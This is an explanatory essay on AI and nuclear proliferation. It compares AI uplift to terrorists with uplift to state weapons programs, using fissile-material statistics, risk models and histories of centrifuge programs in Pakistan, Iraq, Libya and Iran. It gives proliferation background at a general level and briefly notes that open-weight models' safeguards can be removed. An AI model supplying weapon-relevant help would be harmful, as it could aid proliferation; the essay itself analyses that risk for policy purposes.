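# State Weapons Programs, Terrorists and the Risk of AI Help with Nuclear Weapons

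## What a nuclear weapon requires and whom AI might help

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or warhead that gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, or from both splitting heavy nuclei and fusing light ones. The United States built the first in 1945. Nine states have them today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge having them. Together they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

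In the last few years, AI has added a new worry to the old ones about how that list might grow. Large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can explain technical subjects, write scientific software and carry out long research tasks. AI companies and some laws name nuclear weapons among the dangers of such models, and the concern is usually that a model would help an amateur or a terrorist. A rival view holds that an amateur has no material to build a bomb from, and that the people a model could really help are scientists working for governments. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly what building a nuclear weapon involves.

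### Getting the material

A nuclear explosive requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium is unsuitable because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter atoms from the slightly heavier ones. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent uranium-235 and above, and weapons-grade uranium is around 90 percent. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces but forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing.

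The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, plans its work around a unit called the significant quantity. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. The figure for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, which gives some idea of how much sorting enrichment involves.

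The significant quantity is a planning number for inspectors, and it allows for losses in manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. Moore adds that if the IAEA used the same value, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford. The unit is therefore partly a budget decision, but it is good enough for a sense of scale.

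Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. If all of it was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to an Associated Press story published by Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (November 2026).

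### Turning it into a weapon

Weaponization is everything between having fissile material and having a usable weapon: design, manufacture, assembly and proof that the thing works. It needs far less space than making the material does. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large, visible plants, whereas weaponization can go on in small laboratories or at scattered sites. (Delivery, meaning the missile or aircraft, is a further problem with its own engineers.)

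The IAEA estimates that a state holding plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal could turn it into finished bomb components in seven to ten days. It allows one to three months if the state starts from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it starts from uranium containing less than 20 percent uranium-235. These "conversion times" assume that all the facilities exist, that the staff have rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and that the state has already made, assembled and tested every non-nuclear part of the device. They also exclude final assembly. This approach is sensible for inspectors, who want to err on the side of alarm, but it leaves out most of the learning, so the figures are useless as an estimate of how long a newcomer would take.

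States have traditionally proved that a nuclear weapon works by exploding one. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states have done so openly, and Israel is the exception. A test also alerts other countries, because an international network monitors the ground, sea and air for signs of explosions and samples the atmosphere for radioactive traces. A state that wants to avoid testing has to gain confidence in its weapon another way, such as through experiments on parts of the device, computer simulation or a design that somebody else has already proved.

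Researchers disagree about how far simulation can go. Allison and Herzog think it can increasingly do work that once took full-scale tests. Bajema and Zarka (2025) are more doubtful in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for a US Defense Department agency that drew on a survey and interviews with weapons experts. They stress that a promising simulation may not hold up in a real experiment, and that nuclear processes leave little room for error. Both views could be right, since simulation might spare a program many experiments and still leave its leaders unsure about the finished weapon.

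### The treaty and the inspectors

Nearly every state belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to give the weapons to anyone and not to help other states get them. The other members promise not to make or acquire them and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them, so the drafters were already worried about advice as well as hardware. Members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which many of them read as covering enrichment. They can leave on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

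The members without weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. In 2024 the IAEA applied them in 190 states, with more than 3,000 verification visits and other field activities. The agency checks declared material largely through bookkeeping backed by measurement. Ruling out a secret plant is much harder, and for that it relies on an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. For 2025 it drew its strongest conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, for 75 states. It was still evaluating another 63 states with the protocol in force, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the agency's board. Inspections also depend on states letting inspectors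 in. As of November 2026 Iran had given them no access to the bombed sites since the strikes, and the IAEA could not verify what had become of the 440.9 kilograms.

A state can therefore make considerable progress toward a weapon without breaking any promise. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced treaty members that know how to run the complete fuel cycle, from uranium ore to reprocessing, and have not built weapons. States with much of the necessary technology and no bomb are called latent states. They matter here because they are the obvious candidates for a program that can obtain nuclear material but lacks something else.

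### Know-how, and what counts as help

Some of what a weapons program has to learn is published, but some is tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by practice or from someone experienced. A bread recipe, for example, can list the ingredients and oven temperature and tell the cook to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic, but a beginner doesn't know what that feels like and will probably make a few bad loaves before learning. Similarly, a workshop can have a published account of an industrial process and still be unable to run it reliably.

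The example also shows why people disagree about whether AI can close the gap. A baker on the telephone could help the beginner quite a lot by asking whether the dough sticks to the bowl and suggesting what to change, but she could not handle the dough for him. Bajema and Zarka emphasize that limit, arguing that a model can set down expert insights and suggest ways to troubleshoot but cannot replace the dexterity and judgment of experienced technicians. Allison and Herzog emphasize the help. They expect models to walk less experienced staff through steps that used to require a veteran, and in their worst case a leading AI system rivals a whole weapon design team within a few years. Neither pair had watched a weapons program use a modern model, so these are forecasts, and the best check on them is the history of past programs.

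Uplift is how much more someone can achieve with an AI model than without it. Without the model, the actor still has textbooks, search engines, ordinary engineering software and any experts he can hire. A model that correctly answers a hard physics question gives no uplift to a laboratory that already employs someone who knows the answer, or to a student who can't use it. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for novices and "raising the ceiling" for skilled users, but the comparison is the same in both cases, and uplift in the broader sense covers government laboratories as well as beginners.

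### The argument in three claims

The case for worrying about states more than terrorists comes down to this:

1. What stops terrorists from building a nuclear weapon is lack of fissile material, not lack of knowledge.
2. Lack of know-how slows some states that have fissile material or could make it.
3. The nuclear capabilities of an AI model should therefore count as dangerous when they would significantly help a state program, meaning an organized government effort with staff, money and territory.

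The claim about terrorists has the widest support. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, says a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, a bigger obstacle than hazardous knowledge. Lackner and Kara agree in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025). They think a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that a group with material might be able to build a crude device using public information. The two documents are not independent, since the Forum funded the workshops behind both.

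The chance of ending up with a weapon is the chance of getting the material multiplied by the chance of making a weapon from it, so advice on making one adds little for anyone who is unlikely to get material. In an invented example, a state has a 90 percent chance of getting material and a 50 percent chance of then making a weapon. If AI advice raises the 50 percent to 70, the state's overall chance rises from 45 percent to 63. A terrorist group has a 0.1 percent chance of getting material and a 20 percent chance of then making a weapon. If the same advice raises the 20 percent to 28, the group's overall chance also rises by two-fifths, but only from 2 in 10,000 to 2.8. The calculation assumes that AI doesn't help either of them get material. If it could help a group steal material, the comparison would change, and theft is one of the two outcomes the Forum's experts feared most.

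The claim about states is less secure. Bajema and Zarka report that the experts they interviewed expected capable states to gain the most from AI across weapons of mass destruction generally, but their study concludes that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear program. The word "some" is also needed in the claim, because a program can stall for lack of money or imported parts, or because its leaders lost interest, as well as because its scientists cannot make a process run.

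Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true. If a terrorist group obtained material from a careless facility or a friendly government, advice to terrorists would matter a great deal, but a lack of know-how would still slow some states. If industry and politics turned out to be almost the only things slowing states, terrorists would be no better off, and the sensible conclusion might be that AI models add little nuclear danger of any kind. The claim about how to define danger is a recommendation, which the two factual claims do not establish on their own. It also requires, at least, that a model can supply the know-how states lack and that the rule is workable. A developer may be unable to measure how much a model helps a secret government laboratory, or to withhold that help from a state that can train or steal its own model. One could also accept everything said about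 states and still want an additional rule for novices.

AI could help a state's nuclear weapons program in three ways. The most obvious is to let a program succeed that would otherwise have failed, which could create a tenth nuclear-armed state. AI could also speed up a program that would have succeeded anyway, leaving other governments less time to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack. Finally, it could make a program harder to detect, because a state that can use a model in place of some foreign specialists or conspicuous experiments gives intelligence services less to notice. A program can also trade one gain for another, by using the months it saves to work more secretly. A model could therefore be dangerous without improving a state's chance of eventual success, and a test that only measured whether the state could now build something it could not build before would miss that danger.

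## Why lack of fissile material stops terrorists, and what advice is worth without it

### Making the material or taking it

A terrorist group can try to make fissile material, steal it, buy it from a thief or get it from a friendly government. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, think it virtually inconceivable that a group could make plutonium or highly enriched uranium on its own. They cite a US Defense Department judgment that producing the material accounts for 90 percent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. Production also took more than 90 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first bombs.

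The obstacle to making fissile material is mostly industrial. Enrichment is hard because the two kinds of uranium atom behave almost identically in any chemical reaction. Plutonium can be separated chemically, but spent fuel is so radioactive that workers can hardly repair a reprocessing plant once it is running. Bunn and Wier note that some commercial plants in the United States and Britain closed soon after opening because of this. A government can build another plant after such a failure, but a group in hiding would probably get one try at most.

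So the group has to take material that a state has already made, and there is plenty of it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025 (*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, 2026). The plutonium alone is about 71,000 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

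Most of the uranium, about 1,100 tonnes, is in weapons or available for them, and states without nuclear weapons have only about 4 tonnes. By contrast, about 430 of the 570 tonnes of plutonium are not available for weapons, including 116.8 tonnes that Britain has declared civilian, 99.5 tonnes in France and 44.4 tonnes that belong to Japan. International inspection or monitoring covers roughly 173 tonnes of the two materials together, less than a tenth of the total, and the world relies on the owners to guard the rest. The 173 tonnes include 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium under an agreement with the United States that probably no longer involves any inspections.

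The total amount of fissile material is a poor guide to the danger, because thieves look for the worst-guarded building. Thirty kilograms under poor security may matter more than a thousand tonnes under good security. In 2006 Bunn and Wier counted hundreds of buildings with such material in more than forty countries, under security that ranged from "excellent to appalling". In a companion article, *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) described research reactors that held highly enriched uranium and were protected by no more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. He found it puzzling that no terrorist group was known to have attacked a nuclear site in a clear attempt to steal nuclear material.

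Other people have stolen nuclear material. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily, lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 359 had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use, 1,120 were of unclear intent, and 3,147 were probably innocent, such as medical or industrial sources thrown out with scrap metal. Only about 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material of any kind, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). When police or customs officers seized material that might be usable in a weapon, they mostly found grams. A few seizures involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

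According to an older IAEA fact sheet (2019), the worst confirmed incidents of trafficking or malicious use between 1993 and 2018 included twelve with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium. That is a small number for a 25-year period that began soon after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The list also omits successful sales, and the IAEA does not know how many there have been. Still, the sellers it does know about were mostly opportunists who wanted money and had little technical skill, and some were selling fakes. A group trying to collect 25 kilograms from such people, a few grams at a time, would have to make a great many purchases without ever dealing with an undercover police officer.

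### With the material in hand

There is more disagreement about what a group could do with enough material. Bunn and Wier think a capable and well-organized group might well be able to build a crude bomb. They rely heavily on official studies, including a 1977 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which concluded that a small group with no access to secret literature could possibly design and build such a bomb. In November 2001 the CIA judged there was a real possibility of al Qaeda developing a crude device.

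They regard *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987), by Carson Mark and four other American specialists, as perhaps the most authoritative public treatment, partly because experts with different views had to agree on the wording. Mark and his colleagues distinguished crude devices from sophisticated ones. A passage in *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, a University of Vermont file of evidence for debaters, rules out sophisticated devices for a "fly-by-night terrorist group" but calls them conceivable for a program with national support. Such a program would have the facilities, the money and an established workplace for as long as the job took.

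In the 1960s the US government asked young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a workable design. Decades later, at the request of Senator Joseph Biden, the national weapons laboratories built a device whose parts, apart from the nuclear material, anyone could legally buy. Both episodes are worrying, but the physicists never had to build anything, and the laboratories employ some of the most experienced weapon builders in the world.

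The political scientist John Mueller thinks this is far too gloomy. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he quotes two physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory who concluded that a group without a state behind it could hardly build a bomb. Stephen Younger, a former head of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, also thought it farfetched that a group could do so working in isolation with unreliable electricity and few tools. Mueller's case would hold even if the engineering were easy, because terrorists would also have to corrupt insiders who might sell them junk or turn them in, smuggle the material past criminals who might prefer the reward money, recruit skilled people willing to throw away their careers, and keep the whole team quiet for months. Then they would have to get a heavy object into the target country.

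Levi's 2007 book *On Nuclear Terrorism* falls between these positions. He accepts that terrorists could build a device, but he thinks the job is harder than many accounts suggest and that its length gives governments more chances to stop it. Potter's review of the book, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, explains that the defense can defeat a plot by stopping it at any single stage. Levi uses cocaine smuggling as an example, citing estimates that a shipment leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 percent chance of arriving. A drug smuggler can accept those odds because he sends many shipments, but a group with only enough uranium for one bomb might not risk it.

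Much of the disagreement is about which terrorists the writer has in mind. Bunn and Wier imagine a sophisticated group that needs only one crude, unsafe and unreliable device, while Younger imagines a group without reliable electricity. Al Qaeda, the most frequently cited candidate, seems to have been closer to Younger's picture. Mueller reports that a computer the group left behind in Afghanistan showed only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for crude chemical work. He adds that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, reportedly said the nuclear effort never went beyond searching the internet. Bunn and Wier agree that the known efforts were modest, but reply that some of the leaders were technically literate and could have recruited better people.

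On either account, advice from an AI model matters less than one might expect. If Bunn and Wier are right, a competent group could find most of what it needed in a library in 1977, so a model would mainly save it time. If Mueller is right, most of the obstacles are the risk of betrayal and the difficulty of smuggling and keeping the plot secret, and a model cannot ensure that accomplices stay loyal.

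AI could matter in cases between these two. A group might have the fissile material and a few moderately competent people, but get stuck on a practical problem that a good adviser could talk them through. A model that replaced two or three specialists would also leave fewer people to recruit and fewer who might talk to the police, which would reduce Mueller's obstacles of recruitment and secrecy. But it would only help a group that already had the material, so the next question is how likely that is.

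### One in eighteen or one in a million

Bunn and Mueller have both made numerical estimates for a terrorist nuclear plot, and their estimates are very far apart. Bunn supposes that two groups in the world are capable enough to have some chance of success, and that each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or material, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. He then divides the attempts among four routes.

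| Route to the material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

An attempt therefore has a 20 percent chance of obtaining fissile material. Bunn puts the chance of turning it into a working bomb at 40 percent, and the chance of then delivering and detonating the bomb at 70 percent. Multiplying the three gives each attempt a 5.6 percent chance of success. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is about 3.4 percent in a year and 29 percent in a decade.

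Bunn offered these inputs as one plausible set and invited readers to try their own. Halving both the chance of getting material and the chance of making a bomb from it reduces the ten-year figure to 8 percent. Other informed estimates at the time put the ten-year probability between 1 and 50 percent. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called the calculation plausible but would have put the probability about ten times lower because fissile material is evidently so hard to get.

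Mueller lists twenty obstacles and gives the terrorists a 50 percent chance of clearing each, which he considers generous. Multiplying those chances gives them slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of clearing all twenty. If the chance per obstacle is one in three, which he considers more realistic, the odds are worse than one in three billion.

The gap between Mueller's estimate and Bunn's comes mainly from the number of steps, not from a lower opinion of terrorists on Mueller's part. Bunn's plot has three steps: get the material, make the bomb and deliver it. If each had Mueller's 50 percent chance, the plot would succeed 12.5 percent of the time, more than twice Bunn's own estimate. A twenty-step plot would have Bunn's 5.6 percent chance if the group had about an 87 percent chance at each step. Levi gives a similar example, in which a group with an 80 percent chance of clearing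 each of ten obstacles has about an 11 percent chance of clearing them all.

Dividing a task into more steps shouldn't lower its estimated chance of success. A drive to the airport doesn't become unlikely because somebody lists forty junctions on the way. Mueller can multiply his percentages only if each one is the chance of clearing an obstacle given that the group has cleared all the earlier ones. A group that has bribed the right insiders, smuggled the uranium across two borders and secretly assembled a skilled team is evidently capable, and 50 percent looks low for its next step. It may also be able to try again after a setback. One in a million is therefore much too confident, even if Mueller is right that people underestimate the difficulty of completing a long chain of steps.

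A different problem with Bunn's inputs is that no attack has occurred in the twenty years since he published them. That is weak evidence by itself, because even at his 3.4 percent a year, the chance of no attack in twenty years was 50 percent. The chance of getting the material is easier to check. His inputs imply about twelve serious attempts in twenty years, each with a 20 percent chance of getting the material. The chance that all twelve would fail is about 7 percent. If attempts were only as frequent as the known cases he cites, there would have been four to eight, and the chance that all would fail is between 17 and 41 percent.

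Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, and better security may have changed the odds since 2006. Even so, if no terrorist group has obtained a bomb's worth of material, as seems likely, Bunn's estimate of 20 percent per attempt was probably too high. If Bunn's inputs were right, an AI model that raised the chance of making a working bomb from 40 to 60 percent would raise the chance of an attack within ten years from 29 to 41 percent. Helping terrorists build a weapon would then be one of the most dangerous things an AI model could do. The claim that advice is worth little to terrorists therefore depends on the material being much harder to get than Bunn assumed.

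### Whether a government would hand it over

The route through a friendly government would bypass the guards, but Bunn gives it a success rate of only 5 percent and regards a deliberate transfer as extremely unlikely in all but a few circumstances. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue this most fully in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). They argue that a leader would hand over a bomb only if he expected to stay anonymous, since otherwise he might as well attack directly and accept the retaliation. They looked at a decade of terrorist attacks and found that investigators usually identified the group responsible when many people died, and nearly always did when the victim was the United States or a close ally. The sponsor is then fairly easy to identify, because few states sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors.

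Mueller adds that the donor would lose control of the weapon. The group might use it on a target the donor had not approved, or on the donor itself.

This seems right about leaders who are in control and make a decision, but it applies much less to an officer or scientist who acts alone, or to a state that collapses. In August 2001 two Pakistani nuclear scientists reportedly discussed nuclear weapons with Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. By most accounts the talk was rudimentary and they gave him nothing of use, but the threat of retaliation against Pakistan evidently did not deter them from going. Mueller thinks guards would stay at their posts even if a nuclear-armed state collapsed, because they would have good reason to fear a bomb going off in their own country, though this is uncertain.

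AI advice does not obviously change this, because a government that wanted to arm terrorists could send its own experts along with the material.

### What the advice is worth

A worked example with invented numbers shows what follows for AI. Unlike the example in the previous section, it assumes that AI helps the terrorists proportionally much more than it helps the state, and it includes the chance that whoever gets a weapon uses it.

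| | Terrorist group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting material | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then making a weapon, without AI | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then making a weapon, with AI | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain in the chance of having a weapon | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| Chance that the owner uses it | 1 | 0.02 |
| Gain in the chance of use | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |

The model doubles the group's ability to build a weapon and improves the state's by only a fifth, but the state's chance of getting a weapon rises 300 times as much as the group's. Even perfect advice would not close that gap, because the group's bottleneck is material, which it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting. If a model guaranteed success to any group with material, this group's chance of getting a bomb would still be only 1 in 1,000.

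A terrorist group that built a bomb would presumably try to set it off, however, while states mostly keep theirs in storage. If the chance that a new nuclear-armed state ever uses its weapons is 2 percent, the state's lead shrinks from 300 times to 6. Six is not much of a margin in a calculation like this. The ranking reverses if the state's chance of using its weapons is below about 1 in 300, or if the group's chance of getting material is above 6 in 1,000. With Bunn's 20 percent for material, the terrorists' side of the ledger would be 33 times larger than the state's. (His figure assumes that a capable group is already making an attempt, so it isn't quite the same quantity.)

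Counting only whether somebody uses a weapon also leaves out most of the good or harm a new state arsenal can do. A state would probably have several weapons, and its enemy might have some too, so a nuclear war could kill many times more people than one crude device in a truck. Even an unused arsenal can do harm if it frightens a neighbor into building one or provokes an attack on the program, though it might also prevent a war.

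In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan set out their long-running dispute over how dangerous it is for more states to acquire nuclear weapons. Waltz argued that the weapons make leaders cautious because even a small arsenal can inflict unbearable damage in return, so their slow spread might make war less likely. Sagan replied that military organizations, rather than perfectly rational leaders, look after the weapons. These organizations have their own interests and routines, they have accidents, and they may favor striking a rival before it is ready. In some new nuclear states, civilians have little control over them.

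Mueller thinks the spread of nuclear weapons has had few consequences. In 1964, when China was about to become a nuclear power, the head of the CIA thought nuclear war was almost inevitable. In Mueller's judgment, China has made no real nuclear threat since then.

History does not settle this. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there are only eight nuclear-armed states besides the United States. If each of those eight had independently had a 10 percent chance of using its weapons by now, there would still be a 43 percent chance that none had. So the record is compatible with the 2 percent chance in the example, but also with a much higher one. People who agree with Waltz could reasonably rank help to terrorists as the greater danger, even though it is far less likely to produce a bomb. Those who agree with Sagan have good reason to put help to states first, as long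 as terrorists' chances of getting material stay very low.

### Could AI help with the theft?

A model that also helped a group steal material would ease the group's main constraint. In the invented example, doubling the group's chance of getting material raises the chance of use as much as doubling its chance of making a weapon. But the chance of making a weapon starts at 0.2 and can rise at most fivefold, while the chance of getting material starts at 0.001 and could rise up to a thousandfold. If a model doubled the group's chance of making a weapon and also raised its chance of getting material to 0.0035, the chance of use would rise by as much as it does for the state.

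The Frontier Model Forum studied this problem with nuclear security experts during 2025 and published its findings in January 2026. Besides theft, they most feared sabotage that releases a great deal of radiation from a nuclear facility. Such sabotage wouldn't give anyone a bomb, and it requires no skill in making one. The Forum thought AI might help attackers piece together scattered public information, refine their plans and deceive staff.

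The Forum chose its subject partly for convenience. Its experts warned that outsiders can do little to assess AI's nuclear risks without deep expertise and access to classified information. The Forum avoided that difficulty by studying the protection of civilian sites and material, which people can discuss more openly, and it considered only thieves and saboteurs. These limits are sensible for an industry body, but they mean that its work provides no evidence either way about AI help to a state program. Its focus on theft is not a finding that weapon development is the smaller worry.

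In the companion report, Lackner and Kara are more definite about where AI would help. The experts they consulted expected it to help mostly with choosing a target and planning, because those stages depend on information. Some of the experts questioned how much of this was new, because earlier software could already sift large amounts of data. At the most dangerous sites, someone would probably still have to get past armed guards and barriers in person. In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, which drew on a workshop with 23 specialists, Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) reached a similar view of attacks through the companies that supply nuclear facilities. They expected AI to improve familiar tricks such as forged certificates and deceptive messages, though they did not rule out attackers inventing new ones.

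All of this is informed opinion. Nobody in these projects measured whether people planned better with a model than without one, and such a result would be awkward to publish. Bunn's puzzle about why no terrorists were known to have attacked badly guarded reactors gives some indirect reason for concern. Groups may have left the reactors alone because they had little interest in nuclear weapons, in which case AI changes little. But if they didn't know which sites were weak, a tool that gathers scattered information might give them what they lacked.

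Bunn expects groups to make more attempts when they think their chances are good, and Potter, reviewing Levi, notes that many terrorist organizations avoid operations they expect to fail. A model that made a plot look more feasible could therefore lead to more attempts, even if it did not improve the plan. But Mueller suspects that terrorists who look into the matter properly find it dispiriting, so a truthful model might discourage them sooner.

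Most of the remedies for theft are old. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the defenses of nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on the capabilities of AI models. Lackner and Kara expect most of the burden to fall on the people who run and regulate those sites, partly because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has released its trained parameters) and remove its safeguards. Moving material out of a poorly defended site helps prevent theft regardless of which AI model the thieves use, if any.

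AI developers would therefore misjudge the danger from terrorists if they measured it by a model's knowledge of weapon physics. The skills that might help a group obtain fissile material, such as gathering intelligence, breaking into computer networks and manipulating employees, are the same ones that would help it attack other well-protected targets. A model could be very good at these skills even if it were mediocre at nuclear physics.

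## Enrichment and the know-how that slowed state programs

Terrorists would have to steal fissile material, but a state can make its own. Every state that has sought nuclear weapons since 1975 has at least considered using centrifuges, according to a chapter by the MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Some of these programs took decades and others never produced anything. A good technical adviser would have helped a great deal if the engineers could not get the machines to work, but might have made little difference if the problem was a meddling dictator.

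### From drawings to a running plant

A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers connect many machines into a cascade, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next. The machines have to keep spinning for months, and a small fault in one part can wreck a machine.

Much of the skill is tacit knowledge. Engineers can't tell from drawings whether a machine broke because of a bad part, careless assembly or an operator's mistake. They learn to tell the difference by breaking machines or from someone with that experience. The plant also needs buyers, machinists and operators who will tell their boss when something has gone wrong. The political scientist Jacques Hymans writes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that it is difficult to keep centrifuges running for months, but even more difficult to get a large technical staff to work on such problems with enough passion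 and care.

Knowledge of the centrifuge first spread through people who had worked on it. The Soviet Union perfected the basic machine in 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. The scientists went home in 1956, and by the end of 1957 their knowledge of the principles had reached three more countries. American intelligence officers interviewed one of them, West Germany hired two, and Dutch designers learned the basic concept from one in a long conversation at a conference. The US government then paid one of the scientists to reproduce the machine and released his reports to the public. Kemp thinks the reports helped drive the programs that followed, from Israel and France in 1960 to Brazil in 1979. At first a country needed access to someone who had done the work, but within a few years competent engineers could apparently start from written reports.

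Plutonium programs are hard to hide because the reactor and reprocessing plant are large, and satellites can usually detect a reactor's heat. Israel, India and North Korea all began with plutonium. Syria tried to, with a reactor that North Korea is believed to have supplied, but Israel bombed it in 2007 and Syria could not rebuild it alone. Hymans doubts that either material is inherently harder to make, since the Manhattan Project finished both at almost the same time and most later programs tried both. But other governments may detect a plutonium program and stop it before its engineers' skills are fully tested.

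### Four programs

The table compares the four enrichment programs that come up most often in this debate. The starting dates are from Hymans and mark a political decision to seek a bomb, which could come years before any centrifuge work.

| Program | Start | Main outside help | Enrichment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1972 | Stolen Dutch designs, European suppliers | Highly enriched uranium by the early 1980s | Usable weapons around 1990, tests in 1998 |
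| Iraq | 1982 | German engineers and firms | Tiny quantities, none of it highly enriched | Stopped by war in 1991 |
| Libya | 1970 | A complete plant bought from A. Q. Khan | None | Gave up in 2003 |
| Iran | 1985 | Designs and parts from Khan's network | Reactor-grade in 2006, 60 percent from 2021 | No weapon by June 2025 |

Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor. In 1975 he stole designs and information about suppliers, and took them home to Pakistan's weapons program. Kemp thinks the theft probably slowed the program down, although most accounts credit it with the program's success. The drawings were for an advanced machine that was hard to build, and they lacked important manufacturing details. Pakistani engineers had to make compromises that removed the machine's supposed advantages, and it performed worse than the ones countries usually developed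 on their own. Nobody can check what Pakistan would have achieved without the theft.

Khan later sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to Carnegie's (2010) summary of a talk by David Albright, a specialist in secret nuclear trade, senior people in Pakistan seem to have approved the centrifuge transfers to North Korea, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran. Albright also thought networks on this scale were rare because they are so hard to run.

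Libya's program shows that a country can buy enrichment equipment and weapon blueprints and still achieve almost nothing with them. In the late 1990s, Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant, and it also received Khan's blueprints for a nuclear explosive. When Muammar Qaddafi gave up the program and IAEA inspectors came to remove the equipment, they found much of it still in its original crates, as Hymans recounts in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013).

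Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade. It began its weapons project in earnest after Israel bombed an unfinished reactor there in 1981. It did not start on centrifuges until 1987, using an old and inefficient American design. By early 1988 its engineers were having trouble making the parts and running test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. The German firm H+H became one of their most important contacts.

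Scholars disagree about how good the foreign help was. Hymans describes Iraq's program as abjectly dependent on unreliable and exploitative suppliers. Kemp counts Iraq and South Africa as the only two programs that got foreign help sound and timely enough to bring a useful centrifuge capability closer, in both cases from experienced German engineers. Both judgments could be partly right, because a supplier can exploit a customer and still provide competent engineers. The Gulf War ended the work before anyone could tell how useful the help would have been. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also tried to make a single bomb quickly from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years earlier, but that effort also stalled on technical problems.

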